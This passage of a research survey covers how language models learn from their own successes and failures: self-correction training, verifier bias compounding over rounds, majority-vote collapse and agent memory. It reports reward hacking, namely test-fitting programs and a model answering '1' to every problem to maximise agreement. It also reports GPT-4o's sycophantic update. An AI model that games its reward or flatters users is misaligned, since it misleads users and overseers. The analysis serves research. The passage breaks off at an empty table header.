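*S²R* (Ma, Wang et al., 2025) trains a model to find and repair mistakes within a single response. Each training example contains up to four solutions to the same problem, each followed by a check. All but the last solution are wrong, and the wrong ones come from that model. Examples for harder problems include more wrong solutions. The model is fine-tuned on the checks and the final solution, but not on the wrong solutions, for the same reason as in *Reflective Recovery*.

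The checks matter because a model that cannot detect its mistake has no basis for correcting it. When Ma and colleagues asked existing models to check an answer, the models tended to solve the problem again and compare results, which can repeat the original mistake. The researchers therefore also collected checks that test the answer without solving the problem again. In the example above, such a check could be to calculate $7 \times 27 + 1$, which is 190, not 192.

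Like Kumar and colleagues, Ma and colleagues use imitation only as a starting point and continue with reinforcement learning. One version of their method rewards only the final solution, while the other rewards each correct solution and each check that gives the right verdict. The second version compares each reward with the average for steps that had the same record of successes and failures before them, so a solution written after one failure is compared with others written after one failure. They found that rewarding each step may suit weaker models, while rewarding only the outcome helped more capable ones.

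Training on 3,111 of these examples, followed by reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0 to 81.6 percent on the 500-problem version of MATH. Fine-tuning the same model on an equal number of long solutions from a stronger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, raised it to 80.2 percent. S²R solved seven more problems, but it also used reinforcement learning. The 30-point gain also calls for caution, because Shao and colleagues raised this model's score by more than 21 points with random rewards.

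### Corrections compared with penalties

*Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether correcting failures adds anything to penalizing them. Its method, CIPO, runs ordinary GRPO on new attempts at each problem. It then puts some of these attempts back into the input, has the model write eight new responses to each, and applies GRPO to those as well. Failed attempts still receive a penalty, but the model also tries to correct some of them. The method needs no stronger model or written feedback.

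This helps distinguish a near miss from an attempt that is far from correct. An attempt that reaches 192 needs only one change, so several of the eight responses will probably succeed. Fewer will if the attempt is based on a misreading of the problem. GRPO's original penalty is the same in both cases.

The reused attempts include some successes, because the model also has to learn when not to change an answer. CIPO penalizes the model for turning a right answer into a wrong one, and it reuses more successes when the model starts doing this. It also gives priority to problems of medium difficulty.

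CIPO generates twice as many responses per step as standard GRPO, so Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO with either twice as many problems per step or twice as many attempts per problem. They used Qwen3-4B for mathematics and Seed-Coder-8B for programming.

| Training | Average of six maths tests | Pass@32 on three competitions | Average of two programming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 70.3 | 46.6 |
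| GRPO | 59.8 | 78.3 | 52.8 |
| GRPO, twice the problems | 59.7 | 79.4 | 52.6 |
| GRPO, twice the attempts | 61.1 | 71.9 | 50.1 |
| CIPO | 64.4 | 85.6 | 54.3 |

CIPO did best in every column. Its lead at pass@32 is less certain than it looks, because the three competitions have only 100 problems in total, and CIPO solved six more of them than GRPO did with twice as many training problems.

The researchers then removed parts of CIPO one at a time, which lowered its average on the maths tests from 64.4 to the following:

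- 61.0 without the preference for medium difficulty
- 60.5 with attempts collected only at the start of training
- 60.2 with a fixed half-and-half mix of successes and failures
- 57.4 without the extra penalty for spoiling right answers

All of these are below the 61.1 that GRPO reached with twice the attempts, and the last is below even ordinary GRPO. Asking a model to repair its failures was therefore not enough to beat plain reinforcement learning with the same number of responses. The gain depended on using fresh failures, choosing suitable problems and protecting answers that were already right. Ren and colleagues did not report GRPO with the same preference for medium-difficulty problems, so part of the gain might come from that preference rather than the corrections.

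Training on mathematics also improved the model's ability to correct symbolic and algorithmic reasoning, by about two to three points more than GRPO did. The correction score on commonsense questions stayed around 49 percent. A model that lacks the relevant fact may be unable to correct its answer, even after extensive training in correction.

### Guidance from feedback in practice

Hübotter and colleagues tested their token-by-token method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), on 131 competitive programming problems. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 27.9 percent to 41.2 percent with an improved version of GRPO, and to 48.8 percent with SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Feedback during training came from a random half of the tests and the final scores came from the full set, so the models seem to have practised on the problems used to score them. The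 comparison is fair to both methods, but the scores don't measure how well either would do on new problems.

SDPO differs from GRPO in using written feedback and in judging individual tokens. To separate their effects, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each attempt, so that every token in it received the same value, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, which suggests that the feedback is useful in itself. Judging each token helped further, and comparing many possible tokens at each position worked best.

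They also fine-tuned the model on the teacher's successful repairs, the first of the three targets. This reached 42.7 percent, barely above GRPO, and needed twice as many generated responses as SDPO for the same number of steps. The repairs came from the teacher as it was before training, so they may have become less relevant as the student changed. Fine-tuning also harmed the model's other abilities slightly more than SDPO did. The average on four measures unrelated to the training task fell from 43.5 to 41.4 with fine-tuning and to 42.4 with SDPO.

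The content of the feedback made a large difference. The researchers compared four kinds after 60 training steps:

| Feedback given to the teacher | Student's accuracy | Student's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Test output | 39.9 | 0.40 |
| A successful attempt by the same model | 42.6 | 0.41 |
| Both | 48.3 | 0.38 |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5 | 0.23 |

Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's input made the results worse. Before training, the teacher produced a program with the same test output as the failed attempt 30 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent when the attempt was left out. The teacher seems to have stayed close to the program it was supposed to correct. This resembles the collapse that Kumar and colleagues saw, where a model given its first answer changes it too little.

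When no test output is available, SDPO can use successful attempts from the same group as feedback on the failures. On science questions and tool use, this gave an average of about 70 percent, compared with about 67 for GRPO. SDPO won seven of the ten comparisons (two models on five tasks), but most of the average difference comes from a gain of more than 23 points for Olmo3-7B-Instruct on chemistry. Without that result, the average advantage is around one point.

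Test output is most valuable when no attempt succeeds. GRPO gets no signal from a group of failed attempts, but the teacher can still use an error message to work out what to change. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on programming problems that the original model solved less than 3 percent of the time even with 64 attempts. By updating the model after each failed attempt, they found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

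The method depends on how well the teacher can interpret feedback, and small models do this poorly. SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model in one comparison, but its lead over GRPO grew with model size. Mixing in GRPO's advantages helped the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6B) but slightly hurt the 8B model. GRPO's penalty for the whole attempt thus seems most useful when the teacher's corrections are unreliable.

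The teacher can also drift, because it shares its weights with the student. When it changed as fast as the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1 percent and training eventually broke down. A teacher fixed at the starting weights reached 48.8 percent, and one that changed slowly reached about 50 percent. SDPO also shortened the model's answers, to less than a third of the length of GRPO's on average. Hübotter and colleagues see this as more efficient reasoning, since GRPO's longer answers often went in circles. Ren and colleagues cite a criticism that such training suppresses expressions of uncertainty, which a model may need in order to notice and fix its own mistakes on unfamiliar problems.

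*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) uses feedback without changing the main model. After a failure, an agent writes a lesson. Other agents keep such lessons as text, but this one trains the lesson into an adapter, a small set of additional weights, before trying again. The system stores the adapter for similar tasks. If the attempt with the adapter fails, the agent removes it and tries once more with the original model, so a bad lesson wastes an attempt but does no lasting damage to the model.

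### Corrections or more successes?

A system could use a fixed amount of compute to correct failures or to sample until it finds more successes. None of these studies trains one copy of a model on corrected failures and another on additional successes found with the same amount of compute. Ren and colleagues come closest, but their larger GRPO runs add both successes and failures, and penalise the failures. Responses to reused attempts also have longer inputs, so generating the same number of responses does not take quite the same amount of compute.

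Whether new successes or corrections take fewer responses depends on two success rates. If the model solves a problem in a share $p$ of new attempts, one more success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. If it repairs a failed attempt in a share $q$ of tries, a correction takes $1/q$ tries on average, since the failed attempt already exists. With $p$ at 5 percent and $q$ at 20 percent, 1,000 responses would produce 50 new successes or 200 corrections. A correction would take a quarter as many responses as a new success, not counting the extra computation for longer inputs or any outside help.

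Feedback doesn't always make such a large difference. In the programming experiment, the untrained teacher scored 32.5 percent with only test output as feedback, while the untrained student scored 27.9. The figures may not come from exactly the same measurement, but they suggest that corrections there would be nearly as hard to get as new successes. For hard problems that the model almost never solves alone, $p$ is close to zero, so even an unreliable source of corrections could be worthwhile.

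A fair test would train one copy of the model on the 50 successes and another on the 200 corrections, to find out which is the better use of the compute. A third copy, trained on only 50 corrections, would show whether the model learns more from a correction than from a success, or whether corrections just take less compute to produce. All three copies would need to train on the same problems. Corrections come mainly from hard problems and extra successes mainly from easy ones, so a difference in results could otherwise reflect which problems each copy practised.

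## What happens over repeated rounds

If a verifier accepts one method slightly more often than another, that advantage compounds with each round of training. The verifier's mistakes compound too, so a bias that does little harm in one round can dominate the policy's behavior after many.

### The repeated-filtering rule

Suppose a model can solve a kind of problem by several methods. Method $m$ makes up a share $x_m$ of its attempts, and the verifier accepts a share $a_m$ of those. The system discards the rest and trains until the model uses each method as often as it appears in the accepted data. The method's new share is then

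$$x_m' = \frac{x_m\,a_m}{\sum_j x_j\,a_j}.$$

Each round multiplies a method's share by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. With two methods, the rescaling cancels out of their ratio, which after $n$ rounds is

$$\frac{x_1}{x_2} \times \left(\frac{a_1}{a_2}\right)^n.$$

Suppose the first method is a flawed one, such as writing programs that fit the tests without doing the task, and the verifier accepts it 90 percent of the time. The second method is sound, but the model sometimes makes mistakes when using it, so the verifier accepts it 80 percent of the time. If the flawed method starts with 10 percent of attempts, the ratio of flawed to sound attempts after 20 rounds is $\tfrac19 \times 1.125^{20} \approx 1.17$, so the flawed method then makes up about 54 percent of attempts.

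| Rounds | Share of the flawed method | Accepted attempts | Attempts that are sound and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| 5 | 17% | 82% | 67% |
| 10 | 27% | 83% | 59% |
| 20 | 54% | 85% | 37% |
| 40 | 93% | 89% | 6% |

The acceptance rate rises throughout, while the share of attempts that are actually good falls from 72 to 6 percent. Under this rule the average acceptance rate $\bar a$ can never fall, because each round changes it to

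$$\bar a' = \bar a + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(a)}{\bar a},$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(a)$ is the variance of the acceptance rates across attempts. A rising score from the verifier that selects the training data is therefore no evidence that the methods are getting better.

If the verifier accepts the flawed method 90 percent of the time and the sound method 80 percent, the difference matters little over the handful of rounds that most success-only pipelines run. After four rounds, the flawed method's share would rise from 10 percent to only 15 percent. But if the verifier accepted the sound method just 30 percent of the time, as it might on a hard problem, the flawed method's share would rise from 10 to 90 percent in four rounds.

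The rule is idealised because it assumes unlimited attempts, so it leaves out the lock-in that small samples can cause by chance. It also assumes that acceptance rates stay fixed and that training on one method doesn't affect the others. Under the rule, a method the model never uses stays at zero forever, but a real model can sometimes combine things it has learned into a new method.

### Penalties from the same verifier

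It might seem that penalising failures would stop the flawed method. But the flawed method fails less often than the sound one, so it also receives fewer penalties. If a success earns $w_+$ and a failure costs $w_-$, the average score of a method with acceptance rate $a$ is

$$w_+\,a - w_-(1-a) = (w_+ + w_-)\,a - w_-.$$

This rises with $a$ for any positive weights, so no choice of weights can put the sound method ahead.

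Penalties can even make a flawed method spread faster. Suppose each round multiplies a method's share by the exponential of its average score. With a reward of 1 and no penalty, the flawed method's share grows from 10 to 45 percent in 20 rounds. With an added penalty of 1, it reaches 86 percent over the same 20 rounds. Under symmetric reward-penalty, the learning-automaton rule that never commits permanently to one method, the flawed method's share would settle at 67 percent.

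Failures can reverse the order only if their labels contain information that the filter lacks. For example, a second check might never reject a sound attempt but catch some of the flawed ones that passed the filter. It would need to catch just over 11 percent of them to bring the flawed method's acceptance rate down to 80 percent. If it caught 20 percent, the rate would fall to 72 percent, and the flawed method would shrink to about 1 percent of attempts in 20 rounds. Corrections can also supply such information if their source can recognise the flaw.

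*Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues) shows that extra information can improve a filter, although its experiment ran for one round and used no failures. Llama 3 8B wrote 15 answers to each question, and the researchers kept those that agreed with the most common one. Training on these raised average accuracy over six datasets from 22.1 to 34.0 percent. The researchers then discarded the 20 percent of accepted solutions whose training loss (a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to a text) differed most from that of a small set of human-written examples. Training on the rest instead gave an average of 40.4 percent.

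Having the model evaluate its own answers as a second filter gave 38.7 percent without any human-written solutions. So a second judgment can help even from the same model, as long as it doesn't just repeat the first.

### How accurate the verifier has to be

Wen and colleagues' condition for better reasoning was that the verifier accept sound attempts more often than flawed ones. Over repeated rounds this may not be enough, because training also introduces new errors. As before, let $t$ and $f$ be the shares of sound and flawed attempts that the verifier accepts, and let $s$ be the share of attempts that are sound. Suppose that in each round a share $u$ of what would have been sound attempts comes out flawed, because the model copies its training data imperfectly. Then

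$$s' = (1-u)\,\frac{s\,t}{s\,t + (1-s)\,f}.$$

If $f$ is at least $(1-u)\,t$, the share of sound attempts shrinks toward zero. Otherwise it settles at

$$s^* = \frac{(1-u)\,t - f}{t - f}.$$

With $u$ at 5 percent and $t$ at 80 percent, the results are as follows:

| Share of flawed attempts that the verifier accepts | Share of sound attempts in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 40% | 90% |
| 70% | 60% |
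| 76% or more | 0% |

A verifier can thus be quite inaccurate and still prevent a collapse. Accepting 40 percent of flawed attempts lowers the result by only five points compared with accepting none. But as with Wen and colleagues' theorem, the average can be misleading, since a verifier that accepts 40 percent of flawed attempts overall could accept 90 percent of those that use one particular shortcut.

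### Training on unfiltered text

With no verifier, $t$ and $f$ are equal, and this simple model predicts a steady decline. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, ran a version of this experiment with the 7B and 13B OLMo-2 models. They had each model write a billion tokens of text, trained it further on that text, and repeated the process for three rounds. Each model wrote from either an empty prompt or the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage from its original training data.

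The 7B model's average score on six standard tests fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on the prompts, and the 13B model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. The researchers call this model collapse, the usual term for decline caused by training on a model's own text, though the scores fell by only about one to two points.

They also tried filtering the text by perplexity, which measures how poorly the model itself predicts a passage. After one round, keeping the middle third left the 7B model's average at 59.9, compared with 59.5 without a filter. The filter seems to have avoided a small loss without producing a gain. This makes sense if perplexity is a weak indicator of whether a text is true or useful.

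To check that the extra training was not itself the cause, Nakamura and colleagues repeated one round with real text. Text from the second stage of OLMo-2's original training raised the 7B model's average to 60.6. The 13B model stayed at 65.3, while its own text had lowered it to 64.5. (The researchers also report that the 7B model rose to 66.3 on text from the first stage. This is hard to credit, since the model had already trained on that corpus and the 13B model showed no such gain.)

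Falling quality in the generated text may explain the decline. GPT-4o compared samples of the 7B model's unprompted text with the original corpus and preferred the original in 86 percent of cases after the first round and 98 percent after the third. A loss of variety does not explain the decline, because the diversity of the generated text had no consistent relation to test scores.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on "external intelligence" that people build into the process, such as carefully designed prompts and filters. Their results fit this view, but they didn't test it, because none of their runs used such a process. The results also concern general text, so they provide little evidence about a system that can check its answers.

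### Tail narrowing

Even with a perfect verifier, repeated rounds can widen the imbalance between easy and hard problems in data that keeps only successes. Suppose a model solves half of its training problems 80 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. The hard half supplies only one ninth of the accepted attempts, and with eight attempts at each problem, 43 percent of the hard problems have no accepted attempts. If training on this data raises the easy rate to 90 percent and lowers the hard rate to 5 percent, the hard half supplies about 5 percent of the next training set, and 66 percent of the hard problems are missing from it.

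In tail narrowing, the rare and difficult part of the data (the tail of the distribution) shrinks from round to round. Ding and colleagues studied it in 2024 with four models of seven or eight billion weights. When the models made only one or two attempts per problem, they often performed worse after self-training than after training on the original human-written solutions. With more attempts, most of the gain came in the first round, and progress stalled within a few rounds. The models' accepted solutions were shorter and more predictable than the original ones, and they came from easier problems.

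To test whether the missing problems were to blame, the researchers added a human-written solution for every problem a model had failed to solve. Scores improved for all the models, but the added solutions also contained new information, so the gain did not come purely from a better balance of problems.

The researchers then tried to restore the balance in two ways. They either allowed the model up to 64 or 128 attempts at any problem it solved less than half the time, or gave it hints on those problems. In the most successful version of the hints, which they call state reset, the model received the first steps of a reference solution and had to finish it. The table shows average accuracy on AQuA, GSM8K and MATH, the three datasets that supplied the training problems.

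| Model | Human solutions only | Self-training, 8 attempts | Up to 64 attempts | Up to 128 attempts | State reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.0 | 21.5 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.3 | 36.9 | 38.2 | 37.6 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 50.0 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 52.4 | 55.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.3 | 25.2 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 31.2 |

Plain self-training made two of the four models worse. Brute force reversed most of the decline, but going from 64 to 128 attempts added little or nothing. State reset did better on all four models, and for Llama 3 it used about a quarter as many attempts per round as brute force with 128.

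Solving more of the training problems did not always lead to a higher score. Llama 2 solved 99.9 percent of them when it saw a full reference solution as a hint and only 82 percent with state reset, but after training it scored 24.3 with the full solution and 25.9 with state reset. Ding and colleagues noticed that models that saw a full solution tended to skip steps, which makes their own solutions less useful as training data.

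The models in this study were weak by current standards, but the imbalance has also appeared in later models. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) reports it in models that handle images as well as text, and names it after the saying that the rich get richer. The imbalance is specific to pipelines that keep every success. GRPO gives more weight to a success on a hard problem, and DAPO drops problems that the model always solves.

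One remedy tested there was to have the model correct its failed attempts instead of making new ones. This counteracted the imbalance and substantially improved performance. Some corrected answers came without any reasoning, and an answer check alone would have kept them. Discarding them raised Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct's average on three tests from 42.9 to 44.2 percent.

### Majority vote as the verifier

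Rebalancing requires a way to tell which answers to hard problems are right. Without an answer key, a system can treat its most common answer across several attempts as correct. This works if that answer is right more often than a single attempt, which is one form of what researchers call a generation–verification gap.

Suppose a model gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer to each problem. It is right 60 percent of the time on half of the problems and 30 percent of the time on the other half, so a single attempt is right 45 percent of the time on average. A vote over many attempts is right on the first half and wrong on the second, for an average of 50 percent.

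Training on the votes gives the model those five points but makes the errors permanent. Only attempts that match the most common answer earn a reward, so that answer becomes even more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the answer's probability goes to one, even if the answer is wrong. In the example, pass@1 would rise from 45 to 50 percent, but pass@8 would fall from 97 to 50 percent because the model would give the same answer to a question every time.

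Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested this kind of training at length in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). Their method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), makes 32 attempts at each problem, takes the most common final answer as correct and rewards the attempts that agree with it. The baseline for each attempt is the average reward of the other 31, so attempts that disagree with the majority receive a penalty. SRT therefore learns from both apparent successes and apparent failures, but it uses the same majority vote to identify both.

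The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on AMC and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. At its peak, SRT roughly doubled the untrained model's average test accuracy, whichever set was used for training. When trained on MATH or older AIME problems, the model matched the peak accuracy of training with the true answers. When trained on the harder DAPO set, it reached about 75 percent of the final accuracy of training with the true answers.

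Some of this gain may have little to do with the votes, since random rewards also improved this model in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Shafayat and colleagues did not test random rewards, which might have produced some of the same early progress.

### Collapse to a single answer

On the DAPO problems, SRT's test accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while accuracy kept improving when the model was trained with true answers. As SRT's accuracy fell, the model's reward and its distance from the original model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with a few incoherent tokens and the number 1. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also led to a collapse.

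A model that answers 1 every time earns the maximum reward, because all 32 attempts agree. This behavior is also hard to change, because the vote produces no update when all the attempts earn the same reward.

The theorem about the most common answer only partly explains this outcome. It predicts that the model will settle on one answer per problem, which would keep its accuracy close to that of the original votes. Instead, the model gives the same answer to every problem, even those where a large majority of its votes used to be correct. This can happen because the same weights are used for every problem, so a habit of answering 1 can spread from one problem to another and earn full reward wherever 1 becomes the majority answer.

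Another result from Shafayat and colleagues supports this distinction. They trained the model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without the correct answers. For nearly every problem, it settled on one answer, but these answers differed between problems and accuracy stayed high. The researchers suggest that with so few problems, the model's answers to each one soon agreed, which left little signal for further training. On a large set, training on new problems continues to reward any general habit that increases agreement.

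They tried three remedies on the DAPO problems:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets, so a small set of problems with known answers was enough to choose a stopping point. The researchers used 1 percent of the data, or about 170 problems.
- **Fixed labels.** The untrained model voted once on every problem, and the researchers trained against those stored answers. This was much more stable and performed about as well as SRT. A constant answer of 1 no longer pays, except on problems where the stored answer happens to be 1.
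- **Easier problems.** Training on only the easiest third of the problems prevented a collapse for three passes through the data. Accuracy came close to that of training on the whole set with true answers.

Selecting the problems with the largest majorities also worked, so the easy problems could be chosen without an answer key. But the reward on the easy set quickly rose close to its maximum and settled at about 0.9, so the model may simply have had little left to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that the model might still collapse with longer training.

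This remedy is the opposite of the one for tail narrowing, which is to include more hard problems. The model can learn the most from hard problems if it has a reliable answer key, but these are also the problems that a majority vote is most likely to label incorrectly. A system without outside answers therefore can't easily fix tail narrowing and incorrect labels at the same time.

Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, which stayed stable on MATH, had mixed results on the older AIME problems and collapsed on DAPO. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found voting less useful in general. Voting helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which specialises in mathematics, on both maths and science problems. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Rewarding a model for its own certainty, without a vote, led to collapse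 in every setting.

A vote also ignores how the model reached its answer. In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether each line of reasoning was correct, then combined the model's confidence in the reasoning with its confidence in the answer. Compared with training on votes, this raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 points on three of four tests and lowered it by half a point on the fourth.

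Such self-assessment may be least reliable on the hardest problems, where it would be most useful. *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* tested whether the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B is better at recognising valid reasoning than at producing it, using 51 AIME problems that the model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. The model met none of the criteria the researchers had set in advance, though a larger model might do better.

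### User approval and GPT-4o

User approval ratings can also act as a verifier, but people may approve of answers because they are pleasant. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

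OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed how memory was used and how recent the data was. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

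Weakening one reward signal can reverse which answer training favours, even if the scores from each signal stay the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user approval, while an agreeable answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer has the higher total as long as approval makes up less than 40 percent of the reward. Above that, training favours the agreeable answer.

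The new signal included thumbs-down ratings, so this was not a case of learning only from successes. Those ratings might have helped, since OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But if users also give fewer of them to agreeable answers, the penalties favor those answers just as the rewards do. Suppose 5 percent of users give an agreeable answer a thumbs-up and 1 percent give it a thumbs-down, while 4 percent give a candid answer a thumbs-up and 3 percent give it a thumbs-down. The agreeable answer then has an advantage of one percentage point from the thumbs-up ratings and two more from the thumbs-down ratings.

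We can only infer whether this happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI's account doesn't give the weight of the new signal, the balance of positive and negative ratings, or results for a version trained without that signal. User ratings were also not entirely new to OpenAI's training. Its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company already used them to shape its models, and attributes the problem with the update to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither explanation attributes the change to a bias that built up over many rounds.

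However, OpenAI based its decision to release the update partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had used in training. It tried the model on a small number of users before the launch, and the results were good, as one would expect of a model trained partly to earn such ratings. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and went with the users' response. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said it would add tests for sycophancy and block future launches over behaviour problems, even when user ratings were good.

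## Agents that store experience instead of changing weights

A language model's output depends on its weights and on the text in its input, so a system can learn from experience by changing either. Many agents, programs that use a language model to act on a website, in a code repository or in a game, leave the weights alone. They save something from each task and add it to the input for later ones. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the task and $m$ for what the agent retrieves from its memory, the policy is

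$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, m),$$

and only $m$ changes with experience. Developers can therefore build such an agent on a commercial model that they have no means of training.

### One cycle

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a cycle with four steps:

1. **Act.** The agent attempts a task with any retrieved lessons in its instructions.
2. **Judge.** A language model reads the task and the record of the attempt, then labels it a success or a failure. It has no answer key.
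3. **Write.** The system turns the record into short lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some content, and adds them to the memory.
4. **Retrieve.** When the next task arrives, the system looks up the most similar past tasks and takes their lessons.

The verdict in the second step determines the instructions for the third. According to *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), the prompt for successes presents the record as an example of how an agent accomplished the task. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) reproduces an adapted version of the prompt for failures, which asks the model to work out why the attempt failed and write up to three lessons for avoiding such failures.

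Suppose an agent has to find a customer's latest order. It opens a list, reads the first row and reports that order. The list is sorted by price, so the answer is wrong, but it looks plausible and the judge accepts it. The writing step then treats the attempt as a success and records the lesson that the first order in a list is the latest. On a similar task, the agent retrieves this lesson and reads the first row again. The judge still has no answer key and will probably accept that attempt too, adding a second record of the same mistake to the memory.

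Such errors are common. Ouyang and colleagues' judge was right 72.7 percent of the time on tasks from a simulated shopping site. If it were equally accurate on good and bad attempts, and the agent solved half of its tasks, 27 percent of the attempts the judge accepted would be failures. If the agent solved a quarter, 53 percent would be. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) suggests that weaker models in particular can write noisy lessons that are difficult for the agent to ignore.

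### What each design keeps

| Design | Year | What it keeps | Where that comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 2023 | Written reflections on what went wrong | Failures |
| ExpeL | 2024 | A list of general rules | Successes and failures |
| Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) | 2024 | Routines for common tasks | Successes |
| ReasoningBank | 2025 | Strategies and warnings | Successes and failures |

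A Reflexion agent writes a comment on its failed attempt and reads it before trying again. AWM instead condenses successful attempts into routines, such as the steps for finding a product. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out that AWM cannot learn from failures, or from attempts that went wrong and then recovered. Other agents store the complete record of an attempt, or turn a successful series of steps into a program they can run again.

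The three earlier designs are now of historical interest. Hajimiri and colleagues note that such work largely assumed a model that could not complete these tasks by itself, which is less true of current models.

### Adding failures to a memory of successes

Ouyang and colleagues tested what failures contribute by building each memory twice, once from successes alone and once from successes and failures. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash on 187 shopping tasks. Synapse, the first design in the table, stores complete attempts. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of tasks.

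| Memory | Successes only | Successes and failures | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 40.6 | 41.7 | +2 |
| AWM | 44.4 | 42.2 | −4 |
| ReasoningBank | 46.5 | 49.7 | +6 |

Without memory, the agent solved 39.0 percent of tasks. ReasoningBank gained 7.5 points from successes and another 3.2 from failures. AWM probably got worse when failures were added because it writes routines for the agent to follow, and a routine based on a failed attempt leads to the same failure. ReasoningBank has separate instructions for failures, so it can store a warning instead.

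These differences are small and come from one site and one model, so the six extra tasks could be partly luck. When Hajimiri and colleagues ran AWM and ReasoningBank three times each on the same site, the standard deviation between runs was 0.8 to 3.9 points, depending on the model and the design.

Ouyang and colleagues also simulated judges of different quality by flipping some of the true labels at random. ReasoningBank did about equally well with judges that were 70 to 90 percent accurate, and best with a perfect one. But random mistakes are easier to handle than systematic ones. A real judge is more likely to accept the same plausible error repeatedly, as with the sorted list, and randomly flipped labels don't reproduce this.

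*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) found that memories of failures and successes helped agents in different ways. One task required ten pieces of evidence on several topics. An agent with no memory made a single general search and chose tools that covered 20 percent of what it needed. An agent with lessons from failures split the request into parts and kept pursuing the unfinished ones, which raised coverage to 80 percent over ten turns. An agent with lessons from successes reached the same coverage in five turns. An agent with both also took five turns and made no failed tool calls. None of the four agents produced a fully correct answer. The paper recommends success-only memory when cost matters most and both kinds when coverage matters most.

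### Agents copy what they retrieve

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that store whole attempts and retrieve them as worked examples. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another predicted the path of a car, and a third identified attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following, which helps when the stored output is right but repeats the error in new tasks when it is wrong.

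The experiments started each agent with 100 or 180 examples and compared four rules for adding more. The figures are percentages of tasks completed correctly, mostly with GPT-4o-mini.

| What the agent adds to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model accepts | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
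| Attempts that pass a check against the true answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every attempt led to worse performance than storing none, though only slightly for network attacks. This is weak evidence against learning from failures, because the failed attempts were stored as ordinary examples, with nothing marking them as wrong. It is stronger evidence that false positives are harmful. On the driving task, the agent performed worse even with attempts that a language model had approved than with its original examples.

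To test whether errors in the memory were responsible, Xiong and colleagues replaced the driving agent's stored outputs with correct ones and let it retrieve the same past tasks. Performance improved immediately. The gap between the two versions then widened over time when the agent stored everything or only what the language model approved. The gap closed when the agent used the strict check, and after about 2,000 tasks it did slightly better with its own stored outputs than with the correct ones.

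### Reruns from 2026

Writing down lessons and reading them back takes tokens that an agent could use to act. Hajimiri and colleagues therefore compared agents with different memory designs, limited to 10 steps per task, with an agent that had no memory but could take 15 steps. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved on four simulated websites over three runs.

| Model | No memory, 15 steps | AWM, 10 steps | ReasoningBank, 10 steps |
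|---|---|---|---|
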